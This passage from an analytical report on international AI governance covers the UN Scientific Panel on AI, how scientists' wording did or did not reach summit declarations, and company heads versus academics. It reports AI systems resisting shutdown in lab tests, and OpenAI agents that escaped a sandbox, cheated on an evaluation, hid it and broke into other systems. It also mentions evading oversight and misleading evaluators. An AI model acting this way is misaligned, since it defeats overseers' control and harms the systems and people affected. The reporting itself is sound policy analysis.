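The members also wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The executive summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction.

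Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and what remained was the minimum that everyone accepted. But the report's disclaimer calls the text a "broad consensus" and says no member is expected to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". If some members disagreed with some findings, the report is not the minimum that everyone accepted, and a minister cannot tell which findings they doubted.

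The members acknowledged that the report also has gaps. They could not reach confident conclusions about AI's effects on the wider economy, the labour market or the environment. Most of the economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Bengio told the journalists that labour studies take a year or two, by which time AI has advanced. Ressa wanted independent researchers to have access to data on how people use AI. She also wanted companies to report energy and water use in a standard form, because nobody can currently compare their figures.

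The members did sometimes give advice. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". They also wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which was Guterres's idea, "may help" countries pool resources. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an article in Tech Policy Press, treats the fund as the Panel's own proposed response to the concentration of power, and objects that a country's new data centres might still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The objection is reasonable, although "may help" is a rather weak proposal. Still, because the Panel must be independent of the UN, it would have been wiser to leave out the Secretary-General's scheme, or at least to discuss the case against it.

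### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News preview, lists the participants as governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs wanted the report to give all governments a common baseline there, including those of countries that build no AI.

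Ministries had only five days to read the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The report's page offers the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full text only in English and French. That is an odd choice for a report that criticises AI for serving so few languages, and it made the details harder to use for some of the delegations the Panel most wanted to help.

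Bengio and Ressa met member states in New York on 19 June, before the report came out. Bengio recalled that many of the questions were about the concentration of power, the gap between countries with and without AI, and sovereignty. African members of the Security Council had raised similar concerns in 2025. The news coverage had a different emphasis. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters list of findings, starts with the shortage of methods for controlling autonomous systems and Bengio's warning of catastrophic harm, and covers concentration and languages further down.

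Ressa had told journalists that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". This was optimistic for a two-day meeting that included companies and campaigners. In November Guterres was still asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, so the Dialogue does not seem to have produced common rules. The shared report probably helped delegates discuss the same facts, but there is little evidence so far that it changed any government's position.

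### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks had escaped their restricted environment, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human had directed the individual steps.

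The brief's main argument concerns misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Ordinary faults, such as wrong answers, tend to become rarer as a system becomes more competent, but a misaligned system may become more dangerous because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. In the passages quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the members classed the incident as misalignment because the agents had worked together towards a goal their developers had not set.

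The members therefore concluded that better cybersecurity, though necessary, might not be enough. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and to conceal what they do, and safeguards that work today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The members also thought AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company can affect other countries and no country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

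The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It adds that OpenAI's success in stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. Both points are fair. The brief establishes that something resembling the feared mechanism occurred outside a laboratory, but not how often that will happen, because the panel's members worked from company disclosures, an investigation by METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and earlier research.

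They also made no recommendations, but described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Few journalists distinguished these options from recommendations. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reports that the Panel "wants" layered defences, including kill switches. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* says the UN called for a comprehensive review of the technology. Even the UN's news service wrote that the Panel "called on Monday" for changes to safeguards, in a story carried as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The journalists had some excuse, because the Panel's press release quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

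The Panel deliberately released the brief as leaders arrived for the General Assembly, a day before their general debate began and two days before Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bengio spoke to the Security Council. Delegates could therefore read an account of the incident by 40 scientists from every region before they heard from the head of the company involved. The brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, whereas the IPCC takes years to produce an assessment. To move this quickly, the Panel published an "advance unedited version" of a technical text, and readers would probably not return for the corrected one.

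The brief did not cause the attention that leaders gave to AI that week. Most leaders' offices would have drafted their speeches before 21 September, and the break-in had been in the news since July. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in the debate, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. That count covers any mention of AI, but a UN News preview, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), described it as 135 leaders with "concerns".

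### Procedures, donors and conflicts of interest

The day after the Geneva meeting, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the Panel had shown that it was independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the Panel's report does not explain how members chose topics, weighed evidence or settled disagreements. The report names the Panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were "not evidence of capture". They wanted published declarations of interests, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding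 and a record of how the members deliberated.

These requests are modest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and even the IPCC, which keeps them confidential, has a committee to review them. The UN already holds some of the information, because candidates had to disclose conflicts when they applied. In February, Britain had also asked the members to publish their procedures. Morse and colleagues had proposed releasing reports first as public drafts, which would have let outsiders see what changed.

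Tucker and colleagues were also uneasy that the Panel relied on evidence from AI companies while warning about companies that assess themselves. Gill, by contrast, said in a United Nations release that the report's findings were "independently verified". That is too strong, because the Panel reviews other people's research and does not repeat the tests itself. However, one of the critics' examples, the estimate of how quickly AI agents are doubling the length of tasks they can complete, comes from METR, which does not develop models.

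Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They thought the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered existing harms much more thinly, in line with the interests of the Panel's most prominent members. That is true of the publicity, but only two of the report's eight main findings are chiefly about the capabilities and control of advanced systems. The others cover subjects such as inequality between countries, disinformation and children's rights. The critics also thought the report undervalued existing regulation, such as the EU's AI law, although the members wrote that "most instruments needed already exist". They said it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's texts, but the report's disclaimer gives the Panel full discretion over the content, and the UN does not review the Panel's findings, according to the September press release.

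The Panel's defenders could add that the critics have connections too. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts, which lends some support to its argument for disclosure.

On 25 September, in the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) made the more serious allegation that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it assesses. According to the article's headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response. The word could cover anything from an old research grant to influence over a finding, so the acknowledgement alone does not show that money affected the Panel's work.

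Four days earlier, the Panel had published a brief about agents from OpenAI attacking another company, which suggests that donations had not led it to protect OpenAI. But donors can also influence which dangers researchers study. A foundation that invested in an AI company and also pays for research on loss of control might be quite happy with a critical brief on that subject. Published declarations would let outsiders judge the donors' influence.

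### Misalignment or corporate conduct

Some critics think the Panel blames machines for what companies do. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made this complaint about the preliminary report but approved of a line naming design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

The report's wording partly supports him. It defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build or sell them. It says that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, which leaves out the role of the companies that train chatbots and profit from long conversations. Elsewhere, however, it says that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable" and depends on developers' choices. At the launch, Bengio said that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules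 and incentives that societies can change.

The same objection applies with more force to the September brief. A reader could call the whole incident negligence, because OpenAI built agents that were good at hacking, tested them behind weak barriers and failed to notice what they were doing. On this account, the remedy is liability and inspection, and the word "misalignment" makes a company's failure sound like a scientific puzzle. The Panel accepted part of this. Its press release says the immediate lesson is that cybersecurity practices were overlooked, without saying by whom, and the brief describes several layers of protection failing at once.

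However, negligence cannot be the full explanation. Weak barriers explain why the agents could get out, but not why they tried to or why they hid their cheating. If training produced those tendencies, models at a company with stronger barriers would still have them. But misalignment does not excuse a company, because the company also chooses its training methods and decides when to test the results. The Panel could have said this plainly without recommending any policy.

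### One person, two assessments

Bengio now leads both of the main international assessments of AI. This has practical advantages, because he can keep the two from repeating each other and is one of the few scientists with experience of running such an assessment.

The main drawback is that two assessments with the same leader are not fully independent. A government that reads in both that AI systems can recognise tests and mislead their evaluators may think that two groups reached this conclusion separately. They may have, since most of the Panel's members did not write the Report and the underlying studies are public, but the Panel did adopt the Report's "evidence dilemma". Sharing a leader also means that a government that wants to dismiss Bengio as a campaigner can use the same argument against both assessments.

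The Panel's structure is the best answer to this concern. Unlike on the Report, he has a co-chair from another profession and 38 colleagues he did not pick. But without published procedures or recorded dissent, outsiders can't tell how much those colleagues restrain him.

Bengio has also continued his work outside the Panel. On 13 October, he and Hinton were among some 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious AI incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), based on a Reuters story. Three weeks earlier, the Panel had described incident reporting as one option among several. Bengio broke no rule by signing, but a sceptical diplomat could reasonably wonder whether the Panel's brief had presented the options neutrally.

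### Barbados and the next report

Guterres has used the Panel's work to ask governments for more action on AI. He backed the findings of the September brief and urged governments to create an international body to set AI standards, Digital Trends reported. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked them to set up, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times). Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that Panel members would attend, that military uses were off the agenda and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Gill said before the summit that the world was in a good position analytically and that action now had to catch up.

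The Panel's first full annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Guterres will have left office by then. He said in Barbados that he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

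## Did scientists shape the wording of summit declarations?

Governments can ignore a scientific assessment, but they must agree on a declaration's wording before signing it. A scientist's phrase in a declaration would therefore suggest that a warning had reached the negotiators. Some phrases do resemble earlier statements by AI researchers, most closely in the ministers' text from the 2024 Seoul summit and in a call by 22 leaders in September 2026. But no published draft or official's account seems to show who supplied the words, and AI companies were using much of the same vocabulary.

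### How to trace a phrase

Process tracing can test whether a phrase in a declaration came from scientists. The analyst needs an earlier scientific text that contains the phrase, and earlier government texts that do not. There should also be a route from the scientists to the drafters, such as a meeting that both attended. The analyst then has to ask whether officials, companies or campaigners are a more likely source.

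The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes hoop tests, which a claim must pass to survive, from smoking-gun tests, which nearly prove any claim that passes them. Checking whether a declaration's phrase appeared in earlier government texts is close to a hoop test. Ministries did not need scientists to supply a phrase they already used, but a new phrase could still have come from a company. An early draft with a scientist's wording in the margin would be a smoking gun, though the lack of one proves little because governments seldom publish drafts.

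A match between two texts is weaker evidence than it looks, as an illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.3 that scientists supplied a certain phrase. If they did, the probability of a match is 0.8, since diplomats may have edited the phrase beyond recognition. If they did not, it is still 0.3, because everyone in the field reads the same news. Bayes' rule then gives:

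P(scientists supplied it, given a match) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

The match raises the probability from 30% to 53%, just above even odds. That result depends heavily on how often the wording would match without any influence. A common word might match 70% of the time, which would raise the probability only to 33%. A very unusual phrase might match 5% of the time, which would raise it to 87%.

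Unusual phrases are much better evidence of influence than common ones, but only if the analyst did not search for matches. Someone who compares 20 unusual phrases, each with a 5% chance of matching by coincidence, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one match.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most obvious place to look for scientists' wording, because the participants meet to agree on texts. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first dialogue in October 2023. One of its purposes was to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Three more dialogues had followed by the summer of 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from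 around the world*.

| Dialogue | Date | Main message | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Governments must act together on AI safety | Bletchley, within weeks |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines for AI development | Seoul, ten weeks later |
| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements and an international body | Paris, five months later |
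| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Misalignment needs international cooperation | New Delhi, seven months later |

Some participants were not scientists. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and British government officials among the 24 people who signed the Beijing statement. Futurism reported that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement. Such participants help the Dialogues reach government ministries, but they also make it harder to treat the statements as purely scientific texts, because diplomats may have supplied some of the wording.

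Governments did not credit the Dialogues in the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement or the 2026 call, so any influence on those texts has to be inferred from wording, timing and attendance.

### Bletchley: "serious, even catastrophic, harm"

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments including the United States and China wrote that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also wrote that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

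British officials already used the word "catastrophic" routinely. Their National Risk Register, published that August, rated possible emergencies on a five-step impact scale with "catastrophic" at the top. Bengio had used "catastrophic risks" in the title of an essay the same month, but civil servants did not need to borrow the word from a scientist.

The word "alignment" is better evidence of scientists' influence because it came from AI research, but by 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic also used it often. "Frontier AI", the term for the systems the summit was about, suggests the influence of companies more than scientists. Four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023.

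Scientists had access to the hosts before the summit, but so did many other groups. The UK government's *Chair's Summary* mentions earlier discussions hosted by two academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Alan Turing Institute, and techUK, a trade association. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had also gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders and worked with the leading AI companies. Scientists' access is therefore weak evidence that they shaped the declaration's wording.

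The best evidence of scientists' influence is a speech that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave on 26 October, six days before the summit. He quoted the one-sentence extinction statement that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed in May, so the statement had reached the head of the host government. But the heads of the main AI companies had also signed it, and Sunak credited AI experts in general. The Declaration used "catastrophic" rather than "extinction", perhaps because that was the strongest word all the governments would sign, or perhaps because the British never proposed anything stronger.

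On 31 October, campaigners released a letter calling for an international AI treaty, with supporting statements from Bengio and from Yi Zeng, who spoke of "catastrophic risks" (Content Engine, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). Diplomats had presumably settled the Declaration by then, so the letter is unlikely to have influenced its wording. The Declaration also contains none of the letter's main proposals, such as a treaty or global limits on computing power.

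The evidence that scientists shaped the Bletchley wording is therefore plausible. It is stronger for the choice of subject than for any phrase.

### Seoul: "without explicit human approval"

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). But they were much more specific about what a dangerous system might do. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight". Their examples included deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

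DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* reports that at Beijing, ten weeks earlier, the scientists had drawn a red line against any AI system that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Three unusual words in the same order, about the same behaviour, are a much better match than "catastrophic". The wording could also have reached Seoul through British officials, since they had signed the Beijing statement and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit.

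But the rest of the ministers' phrase has another origin. The Beijing red line was headed "autonomous replication or improvement", whereas "autonomous replication and adaptation" was the name that ARC Evals, now called METR, gave in 2023 to a set of abilities it tested for. ARC Evals had already examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies and officials who followed such tests knew the term. The phrase may therefore still have come from researchers, but from young testing specialists without Turing Awards, whose influence would have come more from useful technical work than from scientific standing.

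The influence could also have run the other way. British officials were preparing for Seoul when the Beijing dialogue met, and they may have brought some of their vocabulary to it. The match in wording is also weaker evidence of influence because anyone who finds it has probably been looking for one.

Whoever supplied the phrase, the ministers used it to describe an ability that could make an AI system risky, whereas the scientists used it to say what no system should be able to do. The ministers did not prohibit anything, and left governments and companies to work out together at what point the risk would become severe.

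Companies are a likelier source than scientists for the wording on thresholds. The day before the ministers' statement, UK government officials announced that 16 AI companies had promised to set thresholds, with input from governments, at which they would consider risks unmanageable. Leaders meeting at Seoul that day "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" in their declaration, according to the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so the companies have documentary evidence that leaders took up their text. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports the companies' promise before the ministers' statement.

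The ministers in Seoul also noted the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which had come out days before, and looked forward to the full one. They did not repeat any of its findings. Scientists' influence on the Seoul text is therefore documented for the mention of the Report and plausible for the phrase about replication.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the countries in the Seoul ministers' statement. If the ministers did borrow wording that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing, they did so without the Chinese government.

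### Paris and New Delhi: the warnings disappear

The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign, contains no thresholds and drops the terms "catastrophic" and "severe risks". Its signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, then addressed jobs, energy use and wider access to AI.

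By the Paris summit, scientists had offered governments more material than ever before. Five months earlier, in Venice, Bengio, Hinton and Yao had worked with governance specialists on ways to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They proposed that national AI safety authorities meet and commit to registering advanced models. The first full edition of the Report followed in January 2025. If better scientific advice led to stronger wording, the Paris text should have been stronger than the Seoul text.

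The host's priorities explain the change better. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, while France called its own an AI Action Summit. Scientists may have prevented a worse text, but there is no evidence that they did, or that they influenced the wording in any other way.

Evidence that scientists shaped the wording is also absent for the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic and social benefits. Speakers did discuss safety at the summit. In the session recorded by Digital Watch, Guterres wanted to make human control "a technical reality, not a slogan". Bengio favoured high-level principles without technical detail, because the details would change.

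That is sensible advice for such a fast-moving technology, but a declaration that followed it would be nearly impossible to trace back to him, because general principles could have come from many people. Process tracing works best on unusual technical phrases. "Absent" therefore means that nobody has found a trace at New Delhi, though there may have been some influence.

### The call of September 2026

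On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a call at UN headquarters for control of frontier AI models. The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries, since two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission. The Finnish president's office counts them this way in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), but news reports often describe the call as a declaration by 22 countries, as dpa-AFX did.

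The leaders wrote that "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This is the clearest credit scientists receive in any of these texts, though they share it with executives, and it shows that their warnings were among the leaders' stated reasons. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb's office named researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies together. The executives may well have mattered more that month, because their calls to slow down were news, whereas scientists had been making such calls for years.

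Governments had already used language similar to the best-known line, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which makes it weaker evidence that scientists shaped the wording. China had told the Security Council much the same in 2023 and 2025, and diplomats had been calling for human control over weapons for even longer.

Another passage suggests that a close match can arise without copying. The leaders described AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access" to real systems. Global Issues, describing the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, reports that the agents bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access. The two texts came out on the same day. Unless the leaders' staff saw the brief in advance, both groups were most likely describing the same event from the same published investigations.

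The proposal for an international institution is better evidence than a single matching word, because several of its ideas match. The leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which scientists issued in Venice two years earlier, proposed a body that could "set standards for and commit to using verification methods" to enforce national safety rules. Both groups also wanted countries to share reports of serious incidents.

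The parallels with the Venice text are not very distinctive. Støre compared the new institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards and verifies compliance, but the UN's Advisory Body had considered the same comparison in 2024. Ministers had been using the word "thresholds" since Seoul. No public evidence shows that anyone in Helsinki or Oslo worked from the Venice text, so its influence is only plausible.

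The leaders also asked that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi had raised similar concerns with the Security Council. But governments of developing countries, including signatories such as Kenya and South Africa, had their own reasons to want that access.

Some of the wording is vague for political reasons. Stubb told Politico that he would personally like an institution like the nuclear agency within the UN, but he left its form open to avoid putting off people with reservations about the UN (InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, 2026). He and Støre also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, although Bengio and, by then, several company heads wanted one. Stubb denied taking a doomsday view of AI and named AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks by agents and lethal autonomous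 systems as his main worries.

Guterres's response to the call is a documented case of influence. Within hours, he welcomed the call and urged countries to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification and convene states", according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). His wording is nearly identical to the call's, he named his source, and the order of events is clear. No scientist's phrase can be traced as clearly in any of the five declarations.

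### Which phrases survived

The table follows five ideas through the declarations. The scientific wording in the second column is an early example, not necessarily the first.

| Idea | Scientists' wording | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025, and New Delhi, 2026 | Call of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "risk of extinction" (May 2023) | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes |
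| Scale of harm | "catastrophic risks" (August 2023) | Appears: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weakens: "severe risks" | Vanishes | Weakens: "serious risks" |
| Control | "uncontrolled frontier AI development" (Oxford, October 2023) | Weakens: "unintended issues of control" | Appears: "evade human oversight" | Vanishes | Appears: "human direction, oversight and control" |
| Self-copying | "without explicit human approval and assistance" (Beijing, March 2024) | Too early | Appears, but no longer as a ban | Vanishes | Vanishes |
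| International body | "set standards", "verification methods" (Venice, September 2024) | Too early | Too early | Vanishes | Appears: "set standards, enable verification" |
| **Evidence of influence on wording** | | Plausible | Plausible; documented for the mention of the Report | Absent | Plausible; documented for the mention of scientists' warnings |

Scientists' warnings disappeared from the summit declarations under France and India, then returned after AI agents had broken into a real company's systems. This pattern fits a policy window better than the idea that scientists gradually persuaded governments. The Venice proposals had been available for two years before leaders asked for anything similar.

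### Wording and conduct

A phrase in a declaration can also have no effect on what governments do. No government seems to have changed a policy because it signed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The words with the clearest consequences were the governments' promise to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, which gave scientists a lasting job. The British chair presented Bengio's report as part of that commitment (UK government, *"State of the Science" Report*, 2023).

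Much of the practical cooperation happened outside the main declarations. On 2 November 2023, ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies at Bletchley to discuss safety testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). The same governments agreed to coordinate their research in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). China was not among them. Britain's safety institute did not depend on the Bletchley Declaration either, because Sunak had announced it in a speech the week before.

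The Seoul summit's wording on dangerous capabilities was the most precise of any summit, but the ministers' plan for shared thresholds had no visible result by the Paris summit. The scientists can't fairly be blamed for this, because the governments had set the deadline themselves. But it does show that governments can ignore precise wording almost as easily as vague wording.

The 2026 call asks for mandatory tests before companies release their models, among other measures. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. Most of the companies that would have to carry out the tests are therefore based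 in countries whose leaders had not signed the call.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments could act immediately by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. His objection is strongest for the European signatories, which already have an AI law to enforce, and weaker for Kenya or Singapore, which have little legal power over an American company's unreleased models and may gain more from a common position.

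On the day the call was launched, the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such an appeal changes. He accepted the doubt implied by the question and said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic means they had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

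## Company heads and academics as competing scientific voices

The leaders who signed the September 2026 call credited "leading scientists and executives" together. The two groups do overlap. Dario Amodei of Anthropic co-wrote a well-known paper on how language models improve with scale before he ran a company, and Yoshua Bengio is trying to build AI at LawZero. But company heads and professors can each give diplomats some things that the other cannot.

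### What each brings to a negotiation

Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Company heads may therefore know about a system months before outsiders see it. They can also delay the system or let inspectors examine it. Academics can do neither, but they can criticise a company's evidence without losing sales.

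| | Company heads | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of unreleased systems | Detailed, but only for their own company | Mostly what companies publish or let them test |
| Power to make commitments | Can delay a model or admit inspectors | Can only recommend |
| Independence | Answer to boards and investors | Usually free to criticise any company, though some have industry ties |
| Stake in the outcome | Revenue and the company's survival | Reputation, funding and sometimes a rival approach to AI |

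Demis Hassabis unusually combines these advantages, since he runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and has since suggested an international research centre for advanced AI, like the physics laboratory CERN, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A minister who hears his views cannot easily separate his scientific judgment from the influence of his role at Google.

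His power to make commitments is also smaller than his fame suggests, because Google owns his laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company. Neither is known mainly as a scientist, but both had the authority to sign for their companies, which was what mattered for a promise.

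### Altman's agency and the Seoul commitments

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA. The agency could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies used the results. Three weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour such an agency.

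Altman's proposal for an international agency to constrain AI companies got a quick hearing, but it did not bind OpenAI to anything. Only governments could create the agency, and none was ready to do so. The UN's Advisory Body decided in 2024 not to recommend one.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating what level of risk from a model it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed, although China's government did not join the ministers' statement the next day.

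Each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. Most published a framework, some only in draft, and some missed the deadline. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework, but they had almost no way to check whether it would abandon a valuable model if its framework required it.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the industry should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies host outside evaluators and coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and he also proposed international cooperation.

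The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports how members of Congress responded. Ted Lieu thanked Amodei and asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models "now and in the future", a guarantee only the head of the company could give. Ro Khanna compared AI executives to priests speaking Latin and asked for Amodei's estimate of the probability of doom. Other AI researchers could answer that question about as well as Amodei, though none could answer it well.

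Amodei published a second part on 30 November with five rules for a future American law, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models.
3. Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
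4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wanted the law to require. It also postponed training its next advanced model from November to January to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment.

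The 14-day wait is weak evidence that Amodei does not mean what he writes. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals every day, so even a sincere one might accept 60 days only if everyone else had to.

### Whether company warnings are marketing

Warning that AI might end the world can be good publicity for a company selling it, because the warning makes the technology sound powerful. Quartz wrote that an earlier Amodei essay read partly as "a positioning statement". The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* was his first major publication since Anthropic listed on the stock market earlier that month, and the company's shares rose 5% that day, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The rise is very weak evidence that the essay helped the company, because the shares had been unstable all week. Before the listing, Anthropic had warned investors that it would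 have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

Others suspect that the companies want rules that keep rivals out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out competitors (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

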